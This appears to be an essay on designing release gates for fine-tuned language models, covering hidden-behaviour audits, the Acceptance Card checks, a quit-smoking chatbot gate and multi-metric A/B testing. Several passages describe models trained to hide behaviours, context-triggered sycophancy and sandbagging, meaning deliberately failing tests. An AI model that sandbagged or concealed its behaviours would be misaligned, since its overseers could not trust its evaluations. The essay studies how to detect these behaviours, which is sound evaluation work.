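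A change may also appear only in a particular context. Another of these models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. Agents that could only chat with the model rarely discovered this. Agents with a tool that made the model write messages from imaginary users found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. So a search can find context-dependent changes if it has some way of producing the context. It would have little chance of producing Qi and colleagues' three magic words unless it had access to the training data.

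Across all the hidden behaviours, agents that could only chat identified the right one in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models not to confess, which doesn't happen with ordinary side effects. But the agents had two advantages over a developer, since they knew there was something to find and could make ten guesses.

### From a difference to a criterion

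A judge can use a description that passes the blind test to tell two models apart. Parts of the description may still be wrong, since GPT-5 often combines several differences in one statement and the test scores them together. The themes in the final summary have no statistical test of their own.

A difference also isn't necessarily harmful. Reasoning distillation produced about 146 findings per run, many of them improvements, while unlearning produced about 11, most of which described worse answers. A gate that allowed at most 20 differences would have rejected the distilled model and passed the unlearned one, which had trouble finishing sentences. The AUC doesn't measure harm either. A value of 0.6 could mean that the support assistant now agrees with many more false statements, or that most of its replies have become slightly more formal.

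Some findings will also be due to chance. The factual edits produced 91 findings per run, of which four or five could be false even if the procedure worked as intended. A team will naturally pick out the most alarming findings, which are likely to look worse than they are because they stand out partly by chance. In *AuditBench*, the scan flagged other strange behaviours besides the extra user messages. The researchers sampled about 17,000 new answers, found each of these behaviours less than 1% of the time, and concluded that the original cases were probably flukes.

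A finding therefore needs fresh data before it can become a criterion. Suppose a search turns up the finding that the support assistant "often begins by telling customers they are right". The company first has to decide what would count as harm, presumably agreeing with false statements rather than opening in a friendly way. It then needs new prompts, a marking rule and a limit, all fixed before either model answers. The company has found serious damage if the new assistant agrees with 30% of the false statements and the base model with 12%, but only a change of tone if both agree with 12%.

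## Writing the gate and reading a pass

Once a finding has held up on fresh prompts and become a criterion, the team still has to decide how to combine the criteria, what to conclude when a test is missing, and what to do if problems emerge after a model passes. The Acceptance Card, which Konrad and colleagues introduced in May 2026, has the most explicit published rules for these decisions.

### Four checks and what each leaves open

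The card judges the claim that a fine-tuning recipe shrinks an installed gap. In most of the experiments the gap came from sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. If *r*ᴅ is a model's accuracy in ordinary use and *r*ᴇ is its accuracy when the prompt looks like a test, then

gap = *r*ᴅ − *r*ᴇ.

| Check | Condition for passing | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
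| Resampling | The 95% interval for the change in the gap lies below zero | Luck in the choice of questions | Whether the gap shrinks on other subjects |
| Fresh subjects | On 300 questions from new subjects, the reduction exceeds two standard errors | A gain tied to the original subjects | How the recipe works, and whether it transfers |
| Mechanism | The change in the weights fits the mechanism the developer claims | A wrong explanation | Whether the recipe works at all |
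| Transfer | The same recipe shrinks a gap on another task by a similar amount | A gain confined to one task | Safety in general |

The resampling check uses 48 questions, each in 20 wordings. It resamples whole questions because a model that gets one wording right will often get the others right. When Konrad and colleagues treated the wordings as independent, the interval for one recipe narrowed from 22.7 points to 10.4, enough to turn some failures into passes.

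The mechanism check measures how far the recipe moved the weights in two directions, one that matters for the task and one that creates the gap. If the second movement is at least 0.6 times the first, the recipe counts as general shrinkage, which damps everything the model learned. A lower ratio means the recipe targeted the gap. Either result can pass if it matches what the developer said the recipe does.

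A claim gets a "full-card pass" only if it passes all four checks. A "near miss" passes some of them. "Missing evidence" means nobody ran a check, and "undefined" means the check couldn't produce a meaningful result. These last two labels don't count as evidence against the recipe. Most release gates would benefit from the same distinction, because a dashboard with only green and red has to show an unrun test as either a pass or a failure.

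### The audit and its near miss

None of the 46 entries in the audit earned a full pass, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Some are untreated baselines, and many others repeat a recipe with a different seed or setting. Only 14 had results for the resampling check. Three of these passed, all runs of one recipe, and all three then failed on fresh subjects. Only one entry, SafeLoRA, had a score on every check. It failed all four, or three under a more generous reading of its claimed mechanism.

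SafeLoRA shrank the gap by 30.0 points on the second task but only 2.7 on the original, and it failed the transfer check because the two reductions were too different. The rule can therefore fail a recipe for working much better on another task.

The near miss was a recipe called AC-AdamW, which penalises changes to certain influential neurons. It shrank the gap by 15.6 points on the original questions but by only 5.2 on fresh subjects, where it needed about 7.4. The transfer check was undefined because the untreated model scored zero on the test-like version of the second task. Accuracy in ordinary use fell from 52.9% to 41.0%, and no criterion covered this 11.9-point loss.

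Konrad and colleagues have a reasonable case for keeping that loss outside the gate, since the card tests one narrow claim and users differ in how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller gap. But this is hard to defend because a recipe can shrink the gap, *r*ᴅ − *r*ᴇ, by lowering *r*ᴅ as well as by raising *r*ᴇ. It could even close the gap completely by making the model as bad in ordinary use as it is on tests. On the original questions, the gap shrank by 15.6 points, but *r*ᴅ fell by 11.9 points and *r*ᴇ rose by only 3.7, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from the model getting worse in ordinary use.

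I think the gate should include a test of accuracy loss against a margin that the user sets in advance. The 95% interval for the loss ran from 2.1 to 22.5 points, so this recipe would have failed a non-inferiority test at any margin below 22.5.

The main experiments used only Gemma-2-2B-it, which has about 2 billion parameters. The researchers also spot-checked three other models, and on one of them, Llama-3-8B, even the direction of the untreated gap depended on the size of the evaluation. They respond to the objection that the card is too strict by showing that a pass is logically possible and that their software returns one for an invented card. But they scored only one real recipe on all four checks, so the audit can't show whether a good recipe would pass.

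### A gate for a public-health chatbot

*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* (King, Banks and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for a whole product and tries it on a text-message chatbot that helps smokers in Utah find support for quitting. The chatbot was GPT-4o with added instructions and documents. It was not fine-tuned, but the framework also covers fine-tuned models.

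A model from a different company writes 100 questions on relevant topics and 50 on unrelated ones. At least three experts then mark each of the chatbot's replies as problematic or not, using a definition the team agreed beforehand. A reply counts as problematic if two or more experts mark it that way. The chatbot passes if at most 5 of the 100 relevant replies and at most 2 of the 50 unrelated ones are problematic. The experts' agreement coefficient must also be at least 0.80.

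The off-topic questions check whether the chatbot steers people back to its subject. They also make the experts read replies that a test of smoking advice would never produce, which gives them some chance of noticing a problem nobody anticipated.

The chatbot passed in English, with 3 problematic replies out of 100 and 2 out of 50. In Spanish, only 68 of 100 replies were acceptable, and the experts' agreement was 0.45. Some of the chatbot's documents weren't in Spanish, and the test questions were machine translations, so flaws in the test may partly explain the result. The team sent the Spanish version back for revision. A gate run only in English would have missed the problems in Spanish.

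The English pass is less precise than it looks. Three problems in 100 replies are compatible with a true rate of up to 8.5%, and two in 50 with a rate of up to 13.7%. King and colleagues call their numbers pragmatic starting points.

After a failure, the team revises the chatbot and starts again, normally with new questions so that it can't tune the chatbot to the old ones. Even with new questions, each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A chatbot with a true rate of 10% has a 6% chance of passing the 100-question test. If five rounds of revision leave that rate unchanged, the chance that at least one of the five revised versions passes is 26%. A gate should therefore limit the number of attempts or become stricter with each one.

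### The support assistant's gate, rewritten

The invented company could have started its list of axes by reading its training data. For each pattern that training would reward, it could have asked what would happen if the model learned that pattern too well. Many of the highly rated replies begin by telling customers they are right, so the model might agree with everyone. None of the replies refuses anything, so the model might refuse less.

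Each such axis needs a counterpart, or a model can pass by overdoing the opposite. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) added matched answerable questions to a test of unanswerable ones, because unanswerable questions alone can't distinguish a model that recognises them from one that declines everything. Similarly, the company should test whether its assistant still agrees with customers who are right.

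The new gate also protects some broad axes that the training data gives no particular reason to worry about.

| Axis | Reason for including it | Limit compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket accuracy, on hidden tickets | The purpose of the training | Gain of more than 5 points |
| Agreement with false claims | Many training replies open with agreement | Rise of less than 3 points |
| Agreement with true claims | Counterpart to the above | Fall of less than 3 points |
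| Promises that match company records | The replies don't show staff looking up orders | Fall of less than 2 points |
| Refusal of harmful requests | The training data contains no refusals | Fall of less than 1 point |
| Answers to harmless requests that sound harmful | Counterpart to the above | Fall of less than 3 points |
| General knowledge | Broad protection | Fall of less than 2 points |

The assistant passes only if its whole 95% interval on each measure falls within the limit. Refusals have the tightest margin because the base model already refuses 98.6% of harmful requests, so a 2-point drop would more than double the share not refused, from 1.4% to 3.4%.

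Someone outside the training team holds the hidden tickets, which customers sent after the training data was collected. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that keeping questions private makes it less likely that a model has trained on them. Outside bodies can also run hidden tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new American program that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text. If the company trains a new version after seeing a hidden score, it needs new tickets for the next test.

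Before anyone reads the scores, the gate checks that the test worked. The two versions must produce different outputs, only a few replies can hit the length limit, and a copy trained to agree with false claims must score badly. If any check fails, the result is "no verdict", and the company repairs the test and runs it again.

The company also sets aside time and money for an open-ended comparison of the two versions on its own tickets, and reserves unused prompts to test whatever turns up. The head of customer support and an engineer from another team can each suspend the release based on what they read. OpenAI's testers did not have this power in April 2025. In King and colleagues' framework, any one expert can send a serious safety concern to the project's leaders, even if the other experts saw nothing wrong.

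Finally, the company releases the assistant to 5% of customers before the rest. Staff pick out the first 200 conversations in which a customer says something false, and the company restores the old version if the assistant agrees with the false statement in more than 36 of them. The chance of this is less than 1% if the assistant's true rate of agreement is still 12%, but it is almost certain if the rate is 31%. The rule doesn't use customers' ratings, because customers may like being told that they are right.

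The original assistant would have failed this gate, but I wrote the gate knowing what had gone wrong. A real company might read the same replies and worry about something else. The open-ended comparison and staged release are meant to catch changes the company didn't think to list.

### The price of a long gate

The new gate has seven criteria instead of three, and each added criterion makes a good model more likely to fail. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) addresses this problem for Spotify, which tests changes to its app on some of its users.

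Their remedy is to share out the permitted risk of failing a good change. With *G* protected measures, one test for a gain and an overall risk of β, each test gets a risk of

β/(*G* + 1).

For the support assistant, *G* is 6 and β is 20%, so each test needs about 97% power. If fine-tuning changes 2% of the marks on refusals and 10% on the other protected axes, the six protected tests need about 15,400 questions in total, compared with 8,100 at 80% power each. Both versions have to answer every question, and someone has to check a sample of the marks by hand.

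Schultzberg and colleagues also describe a cheaper kind of protection. Spotify's rule has four conditions for releasing a change:

- at least one target measure has significantly improved;
- every protected measure is within its margin;
- no measure, including some that have no margin, has got significantly worse;
- the experiment passes checks on its own validity.

The third condition lets a team check many axes with small samples. Suppose the support company adds 30 axes with 100 prompts each and divides a 5% risk of false alarm among them. Each test would almost always miss a 3-point loss, but it would detect a rise as large as the assistant's, from 12% to 31%, more than 80% of the time. An undamaged model that would otherwise pass 80% of the time would pass about 76% of the time. This is a good use of 3,000 prompts for finding large changes on axes where the team doesn't expect them.

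Spotify applies the third condition to its protected measures too, so a loss small enough to tolerate can still block a release if the test is large enough to detect it. The support company could investigate such a loss instead of blocking the release, since it chose its margins to allow small losses.

How long a gate should be depends partly on whether the developer can undo a mistake. The support company can restore its old assistant within hours and may reasonably accept wider margins on some axes. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so it has more reason to use a longer gate and accept that this will delay the release of some good models.

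### When bad news arrives after a pass

Suppose the company had used its original three-criterion gate and the assistant had passed. Before release, a support manager reads some of the assistant's draft replies and finds one confirming a five-year warranty that doesn't exist, an error that none of the three criteria covers.

The manager should be able to stop the release, because a veto can't turn a bad model's failure into a pass. However biased or careless the person with the veto is,

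P(passes and no veto | damaged) ≤ P(passes | damaged).

Schultzberg and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that adding tests for deterioration can only lower the rate of false passes. The manager has found a reason not to declare success, and preregistration mainly protects against people who look for reasons to declare it.

However, the inequality covers one model and one claim, and a veto can do harm outside those limits. Suppose researchers compare their own recipe with a rival's, and neither does any damage. If they check 40 unregistered axes on the rival's model, at the 5% false-alarm rate used earlier, and none on their own, they will very probably find an apparent problem with the rival's model and can announce that theirs is safer. That comparison would be false, even though the extra checks didn't create a false pass for either model.

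Vetoes also make it easy to delay a release. Anyone who dislikes it can keep checking more axes until one shows a problem. Meanwhile, customers keep using an older assistant that missorts 8% more of their tickets.

The company could honour the pass and release the assistant, block the release on the manager's evidence, or suspend the release while it runs a new test with its own registered limit. The table compares these policies for a case where someone has looked at 40 unlisted axes. Each new test clears a suspicious axis only if it shows that the assistant's loss on that axis is within the margin. Each test has a 95% chance of clearing an undamaged axis.

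| Policy | Undamaged model | Model with a loss beyond the margin on a suspicious axis |
|---|---|---|
| Honour the pass | Released | Released |
| Block | Blocked 87% of the time | Blocked |
| Suspend and retest | Blocked about 10% of the time | Released at most 2.5% of the time |

Suspension does best overall, and it requires fairly little extra testing. With a 3-point margin and 10% of marks changing, each retest takes about 1,400 questions. On average, two of the 40 axes would need a retest by chance alone.

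King and colleagues divide the cases by severity. If the experts still think some replies are bad but not unsafe, and the number of such replies is within the limit, the chatbot passes. If they agree that a reply is a serious safety risk, the team revises the chatbot and restarts the test. If people disagree about whether a reply is a safety risk, the developers, project leaders and experts have to settle it together. The support company would need to decide beforehand whether to treat a false warranty as a bad reply or a serious safety risk, since it endangers nobody but could cost a customer hundreds of dollars.

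Blocking a model without a retest makes sense when a single failure is enough evidence, such as a reply that gives a customer another customer's address. Once a model is in use, the company should restore the old version first and test afterwards, so that customers aren't exposed to the problem in the meantime.

To prevent endless delay, the manager should have only a few days to say which behaviour is worrying and on which prompts. If the worry stays as vague as "slightly off", the budget for open-ended comparison can pay for an attempt to identify the problem. If that finds nothing, the model can be released to a smaller first group. In a comparison between methods, every method should get the same unregistered checks.

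A written record makes selective vetoes easier to spot. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a format for recording evidence that undermines a safety claim. Each card includes what prompted the discovery, which version the evidence concerns, and whether someone found it through a systematic search or by chance. The company should log the alarms it clears as well as those it confirms. If the log has 30 alarms about one team's models and none about another's, readers can ask whether anyone looked at the second team's models.

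None of these policies requires changing the original verdict. The assistant met its three criteria, and the company should say so even if it never releases the model. Reporting that the model passed and that the company withheld it for confirming false warranties is more useful than quietly adding a fourth criterion to the gate later.

### How to word a pass

Konrad and colleagues list the phrases a paper may and may not use for each result. A recipe that passes only the resampling check may be called statistically reliable on those questions, but not a "defense". If accuracy in ordinary use fell, the paper must give the number and may not call the recipe "utility-preserving". Even after a full pass, the paper may not call the recipe "safety-certified".

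Inconclusive results need equally careful wording. O'Hare heads one set of results "no regression detected, equivalence not established", which correctly describes a loss that isn't significant but could still exceed the margin. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how models handle intermediate steps in calculations, calls a gain of 6.4 points "unclear" because the registered threshold was 8.25, and another result "unscorable" because a sanity check had failed. It also labels each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or one whose rule the researchers wrote down just before seeing the result. That last label would suit a retest after a veto.

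If a retrained version of the support assistant passed the new gate, the company might write:

> Version 2 met all seven registered criteria. Its ticket accuracy was more than 5 points higher than the base model's. The 95% intervals rule out a rise of 3 points in agreement with customers' false claims, a fall of 1 point in refusals of harmful requests, and losses beyond the stated margins on four other axes. All prompts were single messages in English, mostly from customers of our online shop. Two reviewers compared 300 pairs of replies and found version 2's tone more formal. One of them suspended the release because of invented delivery dates. We then ran a new test on 1,400 messages and found no rise of 3 points or more in invented dates. We did not test longer conversations, other languages or questions about business accounts.

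The International Network asks evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they leave out. The company acknowledges omissions in the last sentence of its statement, but it can list only those it has thought of. It can give a complete list of what it tested, so a careful reader will treat everything else as untested. If the company had described its original pass this way, it would have listed ticket accuracy, general knowledge and refusals. A shop manager could then have seen that nobody had checked what the assistant tells customers about their warranties.
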